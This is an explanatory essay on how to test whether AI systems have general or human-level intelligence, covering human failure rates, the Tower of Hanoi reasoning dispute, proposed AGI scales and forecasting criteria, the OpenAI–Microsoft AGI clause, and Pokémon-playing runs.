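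By 1911, Einstein had published the idea that a person in a closed box can't distinguish gravity from acceleration, and had predicted that gravity bends light, although his figure was half the correct one. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had reported that Mercury's orbit shifted by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. The system would have to recognise that these results were related and find equations to connect them.

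Historians have started to build models with a similar cut-off. In December 2025, researchers in Zurich and Cologne announced Ranke-4B, one version of which was trained only on texts written before 1913. But it has four billion parameters and was trained on about 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while leading models are trained on tens of trillions. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a model as capable as today's.

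Keeping out later knowledge is also difficult. A scanned book from 1905 may have a preface from 1950, and an experimenter who knows the answer can give it away by choosing which questions to ask. Repeating the test with other discoveries and dates would help, since one success could be due to a leak or a lucky hint.

No laboratory appears to have published a successful attempt. Thousands of physicists had access to the same information in 1911. Einstein needed four more years and the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, to complete general relativity. David Hilbert, the only other person to come close, had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory a few months earlier.

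## If many people would fail a test, what does that show?

Almost nobody could have derived general relativity from the physics of 1911, so a machine that can't do it may still be as intelligent as most people. Readers of Bradshaw's post made the same argument about Pokémon, recalling that they got stuck in it as children. This is a good reason not to treat every failure as proof that a machine lacks general intelligence. But people often fail because they are bored or don't know the controls, and those reasons don't explain the failure of a machine that has had months to try.

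### The argument in steps

1. People have general intelligence.
2. Many people fail a certain test.
3. It is therefore possible to have general intelligence and fail the test, so a machine's failure doesn't prove that it lacks general intelligence.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects the first. Checking the second premise requires a human baseline, which nobody has for Pokémon.

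The fact that many people would fail a test counts against the claim that passing it is necessary for general intelligence, but has no bearing on whether passing is sufficient. The small network that beat Pokémon Red would be just as narrow however many people could finish the game.

Failing a test can be evidence that a system lacks general intelligence without proving it, but the evidence is weaker when more people would fail too, as in the earlier example with Bayes' rule.

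On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used an early form of the argument against Gary Marcus. As Alexander understood him, Marcus was saying that GPT couldn't have a model of the world because it made ridiculous mistakes no human would make. Alexander put the same questions to a five-year-old. In his view, people don't have a tidy model of the world either, only messy habits of thought that come close to one when they work well.

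### Ten tasks that most people can do

Suppose a test for AGI consists of ten tasks, and 80% of people can do each one. If success at one task is unrelated to success at the others, about 11% of people (0.8¹⁰) would pass all ten. The share would be 80% only if the same people succeeded at every task.

| How success at the ten tasks is related | People who pass all ten |
|---|---|
| The same people succeed at every task | 80% |
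| Skills at any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5 | About 38% |
| Success at one task is unrelated to success at another | About 11% |
| Everybody fails exactly two tasks | 0% |

The 38% rests on the assumption that each skill follows a bell curve. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the figure for a real test would probably be between 11% and 80%. A tester who requires a machine to pass all ten tasks may therefore be setting a standard that most people don't meet, even though each task sounds easy.

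The tester can avoid this by lowering the pass mark or choosing easier tasks. With a pass mark of eight tasks out of ten, about 68% of people would pass even if success on one task were unrelated to success on the others. If 99% of people can do each task, at least 90% can do all ten, however the failures are spread across people.

The same problem arises when critics collect examples of mistakes by AI models. Nearly everyone has some weakness of this kind, such as being unable to read a map or do long division. A machine with none of these weaknesses would do better than nearly everyone, much as a machine that solves every ARC puzzle does better than any one member of the panel that tested the puzzles.

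### The case for equal standards

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig drew this conclusion in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They accepted that the chatbots of the time invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but argued that "fixing every flaw (including those often exhibited by humans)" would produce a superintelligence, which is a different goal. They preferred a scorecard with many dimensions to a single yes or no. By that measure, they thought the models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt tasks nobody had trained them to do. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, dismissed their claim as the latest in a long line of breathless predictions.

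Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego made a similar case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026). They assume that people have general intelligence, so no standard that ordinary people fail can be a requirement for it. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that some AI systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", once we compare them fairly with people and don't judge them by how human they seem.

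Some critics reject comparing language models with people. They say our idea of intelligence comes from human minds, while engineers built language models to predict text, so the same behaviour needn't mean the same thing in both. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call this kind of objection prescriptive, because it requires a system to work in a particular way as well as pass the test. They think passing should be enough, and that if it isn't, somebody should improve the test.

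The same mark can support different conclusions about a person and a machine, even when both are marked by the same rules. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that somebody who passes a medical exam can usually do many related things, whereas a model may have trained on exactly that type of question. An equal mark can therefore be weaker evidence of ability in the machine. Equal failures can also support different conclusions if the person and the machine fail for different reasons.

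One common reason people fail a test is that they aren't concentrating, which is the subject of Sarah Constantin's 2019 essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. The essay discusses text from GPT-2, an early language model, including a story about unicorns that reads like a real science press release to anyone who is only skimming. People who skim can miss nonsense that they would catch if they paid attention. The essay's title is an exaggeration, since a distracted reader still has general intelligence but isn't using much of it.

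### Failing and being unable

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what somebody knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what they actually do on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the right form but has made a slip. Somebody who speaks only English and can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge.

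The share of people who fail a test may be much larger than the share who can't pass it, which weakens the argument from human failure. For example, many of those who failed the ARC games gave up within six minutes. To show that passing a test isn't necessary for general intelligence, we need to find people who still fail when they are rested, know the controls, have plenty of time and want to succeed.

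But Firestone introduced the distinction into this debate mainly to defend machines. Image-recognition networks had labelled a meaningless striped pattern as a crossword puzzle. This looked absurd, but the networks could answer only from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from some of the same labels, they picked the network's answer more often than they would have by chance.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For Pokémon, the second would mean showing people still pictures and making them rely on written notes. A relay of players, each taking over after ten minutes with only the previous player's notes, would come close to Claude's position. If the relay also spent weeks in Silph Co., we would attribute the delay more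 to the set-up than to Claude.

Fair comparisons can also confirm that a machine lacks an ability. In 2018, researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network did no better than chance after a million. Firestone found that neither eyesight, a restricted choice of answers nor a task designed for people could explain the difference. That result applies to one type of network, and other systems have since solved ARC puzzles that involve matching shapes.

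The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks researchers check the machine's side of a comparison much more strictly than the human side. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

### Apple's disc puzzle

In June 2025, a children's puzzle prompted a public argument about these questions. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

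To move eight discs, you move the top seven to the spare peg, then the largest disc, then the seven back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three discs take seven moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The models had to write out every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more discs their success rate fell to about zero. As they neared that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle didn't help. In another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

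In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating" for language models, but he thought its weakness was that many ordinary people go wrong with eight discs too. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told him that the paper didn't claim people have no limits, but argued that the models' reasoning wasn't logical, because they failed even when they only had to follow instructions.

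Other critics blamed the experiment. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, noted that the models scored zero on river puzzles that had no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Models also sometimes cut their lists of moves short on purpose. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

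In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed Lawsen's comment as an "error-ridden joke". But Shojaee and colleagues did drop the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They kept their main conclusion because, with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before a model ran out of space. This convincingly answers the complaint about length, at least for eight discs.

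A sudden drop in success doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning breaks down at a certain size, though. Lawsen pointed out that if each step is correct with probability *p*, the chance of getting *T* steps right in a row is *p* to the power *T*. The table below applies this to figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from *Lost in Context* (2026).

| Discs | Moves needed | Claude's success rate | Expected if each move is right 99.77% of the time |
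|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 100% | 93% |
| 6 | 63 | 96% | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 82% | 75% |
| 8 | 255 | 55% | 56% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 16% | 9% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | Under 0.01% |

An error rate of about one move in 435 is enough to explain most of the decline. It doesn't explain why, in the Apple paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

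Checking each step can keep such small errors from ruining a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the puzzle into single moves and had copies of a language model vote on each one. It solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

### What people do with the same puzzle

Marcus wrote that "with practice, a bright (and patient) seven-year-old" can solve the Tower of Hanoi, but he didn't say with how many discs. A child has the discs on the table and can see what each move does, whereas the models had to write the whole list of moves without a board. A person who made an average of one uncorrected mistake in about 370 moves would have an even chance of writing out all 255 correctly.

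Shojaee and colleagues don't report testing any people on the disc puzzle, and nobody else in the dispute seems to have measured how many could solve it. The claim that a seven-year-old can solve it is somebody's impression, as is the claim that a six-year-old can beat Pokémon.

In a well-known 1979 study, recounted in *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), the psychologists Anzai and Simon watched one adult novice solve the five-disc puzzle four times. On the first attempt, the novice mostly searched for promising moves. Next, the novice worked out which peg a disc had to reach and cleared the way for it. The novice then broke the problem into smaller versions of itself, and finally began to treat several discs as one block.

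This supports another reply to the argument from human failure: people who fail at first can often learn. The novice found a better method on each attempt without any instruction, while the models of 2025 did no better even when given the method. A fair test would therefore compare people and machines after practice, as Epoch AI does with its board game. But one novice's results don't show how many people would improve so quickly, and five discs are far easier than eight.

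The results for those models are also out of date. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who blames a quirk in how companies trained the older models and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who has long criticised claims about AI reasoning, agrees that newer models can follow a procedure for longer. But he thinks most of the time they still haven't learned the procedure itself, and instead draw on an ever larger stock of examples.

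### Should machines have to be more reliable than people?

Marcus doesn't think human mistakes excuse a machine's. Cars have more stamina than people and calculators don't make arithmetic errors, so he says we have "every right to expect machines to do things we can't". He thinks AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and he wouldn't trust the world's infrastructure to a system that sometimes gets basic arithmetic wrong.

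That demand is sensible from somebody deciding whether to use a system, but it is a poor test of general intelligence. No human would pass it, so either people don't have general intelligence or "AGI" now means something better than human. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, avoids this problem. He told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not".

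The demand for reliability also fits badly with another of Marcus's replies. When people objected that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program, he compared the test, as Shojaee and colleagues do, to a maths exam that bans software so the teacher can see whether the student understands. But a model that writes a correct program has given a reliable answer. If the test is instead meant to measure unaided reasoning, the model should be compared with unaided people, and then it matters that many of them fail.

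Reliability counts for more when a machine is going to do a particular job. It should then be compared with whoever does the job now, together with their calculators and the colleagues who check their work. An accountant who makes one mistake in every 400 entries may be acceptable if somebody else reviews the books.

### Is human intelligence general?

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to the first step of the argument. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", which makes AGI a misnomer. The Decoder reported that he went further on a podcast in December 2025, calling general intelligence "complete BS" and our belief in our own generality "simply an illusion". He co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which argues that evolution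 specialised us and that we can't see our own blind spots.

A simple calculation supports him. A picture made of 100 squares, each black or white, can look 2¹⁰⁰ different ways, or about 10³⁰. Most of the possible rules for sorting these pictures into two groups can only be stored as a list of about 10³⁰ entries, one for each picture. The brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ connections between its cells, so people can learn only a tiny fraction of the possible rules.

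Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a system is general if its design would in principle let it learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the human brain comes close to this.

Hassabis seems right that the rules we can't learn are no great loss, since almost all of them have no pattern and nobody would want to know them. LeCun seems right that "general" is a misleading word for what people can do. Neither point does much to weaken the argument from human failure. That argument works equally well if it refers to human-level intelligence instead of general intelligence, because a machine can match most people without passing a test that most people fail.

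Hassabis was defending the idea of general intelligence, not the systems of the time. A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said current AI was "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

### A system that keeps failing

Claude Opus 4.5 never got through Victory Road in Pokémon Red, and neither boredom nor unfamiliar controls can explain that.

If a system had even a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of failing 500 times in a row would be about 0.7% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). A system that has failed 500 times therefore either has almost no chance of succeeding or keeps repeating the same mistake. People normally improve as they practise, so the reply that people can learn becomes stronger the longer a machine keeps failing.

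One can still defend such a system by pointing to human failure, but only if many people would also fail after unlimited patient attempts. This is plausible for general relativity, but much less plausible for making coffee, and probably for Pokémon too.

The distinction between performance and competence also applies here. A blind adult could not finish a vision-only version of Pokémon however long they tried, but might do well if somebody described the screen. Before concluding that a patient system lacks intelligence, a tester should supply whatever it might be missing and try again. The text labels in Silph Co. were an aid of this kind, but Opus 4.5 still walked past the key it needed.

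Memory is a harder case, because someone who can't form new memories might never finish Pokémon but could still reason well and hold an intelligent conversation. A machine with the same problem may also deserve to be called intelligent. But it wouldn't be AGI, because most of the cognitive tasks on which AGI has to match people involve remembering things like what happened last week.

Marcus's demand for reliability makes no difference here, because a system that never succeeds fails by any standard. A confirmed failure also doesn't mean that the machine is less intelligent than a child overall. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the assumption that we can rank all minds on a single scale of intelligence. In May 2026, Claude finally finished Pokémon Red, and a model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which mathematicians had been working on since 1946.

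## What happens when a pass mark is written down in advance?

People who choose a standard after seeing a machine's results can pick one that gives the verdict they want. A pass mark written beforehand makes this harder, if it is precise enough to apply. Forecasters, researchers and companies have tried to write pass marks for AGI, but most leave something important undecided.

### Two questions for forecasters

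In the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimate when a single AI system will meet four criteria. Seven months later, Barnett (2020) set four harder criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

| Question | Criterion | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Probably met, but the contest last ran in 2019 |
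| Weakly general | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Met |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT maths exam from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score reached, but probably not within the training limit |
| Weakly general | Learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No published success found |
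| General | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No published success found |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions | No published success found |
| General | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Average reached, but the minimum is doubtful |
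| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a set called APPS, with one answer to each | Probably within reach, but developers rarely report it |

A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "it" in "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big". In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.

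According to Blockchain News, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four weaker criteria as met in February 2026, all but the Atari game. His count is generous about the maths exam, because old SAT papers are all over the internet and a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten. A strict judge could say that no leading model qualifies, though a lenient one could reply that memorised papers no longer matter because models now solve new mathematical problems far harder than anything on the exam.

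The Atari criterion is a clearer case. The OpenAI program that passed the average human score in 2018 sometimes reached all 24 rooms, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and could do nothing else. Both questions require a unified system rather than a bundle of specialised programs. Such a system could, for example, explain its exam answers and describe its progress in the game. A model that can finish Portal could probably explore all 24 rooms too, if somebody ran the test within the limits.

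Metaculus describes the weaker criteria as easy for a typical college-educated person. But one of them is a 75th-percentile SAT score, which by definition only about a quarter of test takers reach. Another is exploring all of Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours, and nobody seems to have checked how many adults could do that.

The harder question requires only that "at least some humans" can meet the criteria, and there may be no single person who can meet them all. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU in 2020, people recruited online averaged 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts, each answering questions in their own field, would average about 90%. To meet every criterion, one person would have to match specialists in 57 subjects, build the car and write the programs.

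In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked, including wrong answers in the key. A system that knew virology perfectly could also score below the required 75% because it disagreed with the key.

A separate Metaculus question, about a long Turing test, has a pass mark that allows for human failure. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants, which is one person if five take part. With five people, the machine can be much easier to spot than a typical person and still pass, because half the judges can pick it as the impostor, compared with one in six if they guessed at random.

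In October 2025, the median forecast was August 2027 for the weaker criteria and October 2033 for the harder ones. By March 2026, Longterm Wiki's *When will the first general AI system be devised* recorded a median of September 2032 for the harder ones. These forecasts are for when a system will meet the criteria, which may not be when people agree that AGI exists. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small play-money market, put the chance that the harder criteria are too weak at 76%. The market's creator will settle it by deciding whether the system that meets the criteria feels like AGI, although written criteria were meant to replace that kind of judgement.

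### Better than which adults?

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale. They rated systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Required performance |
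|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A general system earns a performance level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as "emerging" overall, although it was "competent" at writing short essays and simple programs. They thought "competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

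The word "skilled" makes this standard much higher than it looks. At every level above "emerging", a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose that 20% of adults can read music, and that a system reads it better than 40% of those who can. The system is below the "competent" level, even though it reads music better than 88% of all adults (the 80% who can't read it, plus 40% of the other 20%).

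Even specialists overlook this difference. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as "median human-level" on most cognitive tasks and equates this with "competent AGI". The system in the music example easily meets the first standard but fails the second.

The scale also leaves breadth vague because nobody has fixed the list of tasks. A system that fails most tasks could pass most of them if somebody added enough tasks that suit it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that rating systems unambiguously would require a standard set of tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that a system is either "narrow" or "general" on this scale, with nothing in between, and propose five levels of generality instead.

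*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by DeepMind researchers, proposes a more exact procedure. It divides thinking into ten abilities, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The tasks for each ability would be private, and an independent organisation would check the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. For most tasks, this group sets a less demanding standard than "skilled adults".

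Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten abilities can match at least 50% of the sample. This is true of each ability separately, but not of all ten together. If scores follow bell curves and any two abilities correlate at 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten. A system at the median on everything would match only one person in 11 on all ten abilities, because nearly everyone is above the median on at least one. A machine that meets this standard is therefore more evenly capable than most people, even if it isn't outstanding at anything.

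### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, scores AI systems against a well-educated adult, with 100% meaning AGI. The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10%. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores rise and fall together.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
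| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The definition's website gives scores only for these two models. Their successors would presumably do better, particularly at reasoning and vision, but they don't seem to have official scores.

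Few well-educated adults would score 100%. Full marks for inductive reasoning (working out a rule from examples) require a score in the top 10% of people on pattern puzzles. One way to earn most of the marks for general knowledge is to get the top grade in six Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit. Many graduates would also fail all three of the memory tests in which the system must, after 48 hours of other experiences, repeat a phone number, recite a limerick and recall at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words.

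*A Definition of AGI* partly concedes this point, saying that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just anyone with a degree. A score below 100% therefore can't show that a system falls short of a typical well-educated adult. A deaf professor would lose most of the marks for auditory processing but still have general intelligence. Testing a sample of graduates on the full list would show whether they typically score, say, 95% or 70%, which would give a fairer pass mark.

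Critics have focused on the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90% on speed would earn nine points even if it could not retain new information. The weights have a large effect on the total. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 44%. If memory storage counted for nothing, the score would rise to 63%.

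*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores, because in an ordinary average excellent mathematics can make up for having no memory. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The paper combines a range of averages, some of which penalise low scores more than others, and gives GPT-5 about 24%. This seems closer to how abilities work in practice, since someone who forgets every conversation can't make up for it by being good at algebra. *A Definition of AGI* also warns that the total can mislead and recommends publishing all ten scores.

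The rules about tools are harder to settle. Many of the tests forbid external tools, and the memory tests run in a new session so that the model can't reread the earlier conversation. These rules are meant to expose what the paper calls "capability contortions", such as using internet searches to make up for unreliable recall. But people also use notes to remember things like phone numbers. A model that kept good notes could do many jobs that require remembering things, as the later Pokémon runs suggest, and still get no marks for memory. Banning tools makes sense for measuring a particular ability, but less sense for deciding whether a system can do what people do. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving people and machines the same tools, which is a reasonable compromise.

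### Letting testers search for a failure

Developers can train for any fixed list of tasks. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested a way round this. He uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. It doesn't have to match Einstein or Mozart, but it shouldn't fail at things we would expect an ordinary person to manage.

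In a Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, Legg described a two-stage test. The system first takes a broad set of tasks for which typical human performance is known. If it passes, teams of people get a month or two to look for any cognitive task that people can typically do but the system can't. The system fails if they find one; otherwise, Legg would accept that it is AGI for practical purposes.

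The search stage deals with memorisation much better than a published exam, because the developers don't know what the testers will try. It also suits systems with uneven abilities. A tester who had watched Claude walk past the Card Key could invent a similar problem in a different setting. If Claude failed that too, the weakness would be general rather than specific to one game.

But the same search might also find a task that an ordinary person fails, since even with ten easy tasks, most people can fail at least one. If the testers try 1,000 unrelated tasks and 99.9% of people can do each one, only about 37% of people would succeed at all of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If 99% of people can do each task, the share falls to about one in 23,000.

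Running the same search on a few human volunteers would help the testers compare the machine's failures with a person's, both in how hard they are to find and in how serious they are. Legg's rule would also need to state what minimum share of people counts as "typically", and somebody would have to test people on each proposed task before counting it against the machine. Otherwise the testers would be relying on impressions again, as Bradshaw did with the six-year-old.

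### A contract that depended on the threshold

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft gave the definition of AGI financial consequences that it usually lacks. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* traces the agreement to 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived.

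That definition leaves open which humans the systems must outperform, how to count "most" work, and whether physical jobs are included. Morris and colleagues placed it at about their "exceptional" level, two levels above the "competent AGI" that they thought most people meant by AGI. OpenAI also got to decide when the definition had been met. Declaring AGI could cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's best technology, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it.

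In December 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial threshold for AGI the year before. OpenAI would reach it when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is much easier to check than intelligence, but *A Definition of AGI* objects that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also make billions. A system as capable as any person might also earn little if competitors sold something similar cheaply.

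Microsoft and OpenAI changed the arrangement again on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and would include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

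Microsoft's revenue share was reportedly about 20%, so a year's delay in the verdict could be worth $2 billion to it for every $10 billion that OpenAI earned. The panel was an improvement because it meant neither company could decide alone, but the announcement didn't say who would choose the panel's members or what test they would apply. The companies also set an end date for most of Microsoft's rights, which made the definition matter less. That was probably wiser than trying to perfect the definition.

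### What a rule has to specify

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that a phrase like "better than the average human" does not specify which people, which tasks, or what access and effort the comparison allows. The paper used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychological tests or efficient learning, and there was too little evidence to judge it by economic effects.

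Once the tasks are chosen, a usable rule must still specify six things. The table shows how three of the rules above handle each one.

| What to specify | Metaculus, weakly general | Metaculus, general | *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | A typical college-educated person | At least some people | A well-educated adult |
| Permitted help | Fewer than ten SAT exams in training | Mostly unstated | Many tests forbid tools |
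| Time and cost | 100 hours for the Atari game, no limit on cost | Two hours for the conversation, no limit on cost | Limits on some tests, no limit on cost |
| Number of attempts | Mostly unstated | One success is enough for the conversation and the car | Mostly unstated |
| Reliability | Fixed scores on two exams | Fixed scores on two exams | Fixed scores on many tests |
| Who judges | The website's administrators | The website's administrators | Anyone |

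The amount of help a model is allowed can decide an argument about its abilities without anybody noticing. Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) that frontier models "can't even beat children Pokemon". Gemini had finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but it relied heavily on a harness. Whether Todd was right depends on how much of that help should be allowed.

The number of attempts matters most for systems that sometimes succeed. A system with a 20% chance on each independent attempt will usually fail if it gets one try, but has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Barnett's question requires a system that can "reliably" pass its Turing test, but a single demonstration satisfies the rule, even though it doesn't measure reliability.

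Measuring reliability takes many trials. Suppose the coffee test requires a robot to succeed in more than nine kitchens out of ten. A robot that succeeds in exactly nine out of ten has about a 5% chance of succeeding in 29 kitchens in a row (0.9²⁹). A tester would therefore need to see about 29 successes without a failure, rather than a single video, to be reasonably sure that a robot meets the pass mark.

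The choice of judge matters even when the criteria are written in advance. In August 2025, the consultancy Forrester published criteria for a first stage of AGI, which it called "competent". In September 2026, Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that GPT-6 Astra had met them. Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria early and keeping to them. But it was judging its own forecast, and it passed the model on learning even though what the model learned "dies with the run". The criteria also required the system to be effective only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, which is a strange standard for general intelligence.

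### One run of Pokémon, two verdicts

*hurtling through 2026* also set a pass mark for Pokémon in advance. By the end of 2026, an AI would have to play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and no more help from its harness than Claude Plays Pokémon provides. The forecaster gave this an 80% chance, and would ask friends who understood AI to judge any prediction that was hard to test directly.

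The prediction defines the reference group, the permitted help and the judge, but not whether playing "as well as" a child means finishing the game or finishing it as quickly. When the forecaster came to score the prediction in August 2026, the evidence included Claude Opus 4.7 beating Pokémon Red in about 112,000 steps.

Here is an invented version of the rule that leaves less open:

> An AI finishes Pokémon Red within 60 hours in a single livestreamed run, with no special training and no more help than the Claude Plays Pokémon harness gives.

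Opus 4.7 took about 325 hours, so it fails. The same run would pass if we deleted only "within 60 hours" from the pass mark.

The 60-hour limit prevents a system from passing after years of stumbling about, which nobody would call playing as well as a child. But it also makes the result depend partly on hardware speed. Opus 4.7 averaged about ten seconds a step, so on hardware that cut this to under two seconds, it could have made the same moves within the limit and passed.

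A limit on playing time, excluding the pauses while the model reasons, would avoid this problem. But the limit should be based on how long ten-year-olds take to beat the game under similar conditions, and nobody has timed them.

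## How have tests been revised after machines passed them?

When a machine passes a test, critics often reply that the test never measured intelligence. They may be right, since machines sometimes find ways to pass that require very little intelligence. But a critic who replaces every passed test with a harder one will never have to admit that a machine is intelligent.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) quotes Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, who wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking".

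The computer scientist Larry Tesler says in his *CV* that in about 1970 he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". People usually quote him as saying that *artificial* intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, which is how Douglas Hofstadter put it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

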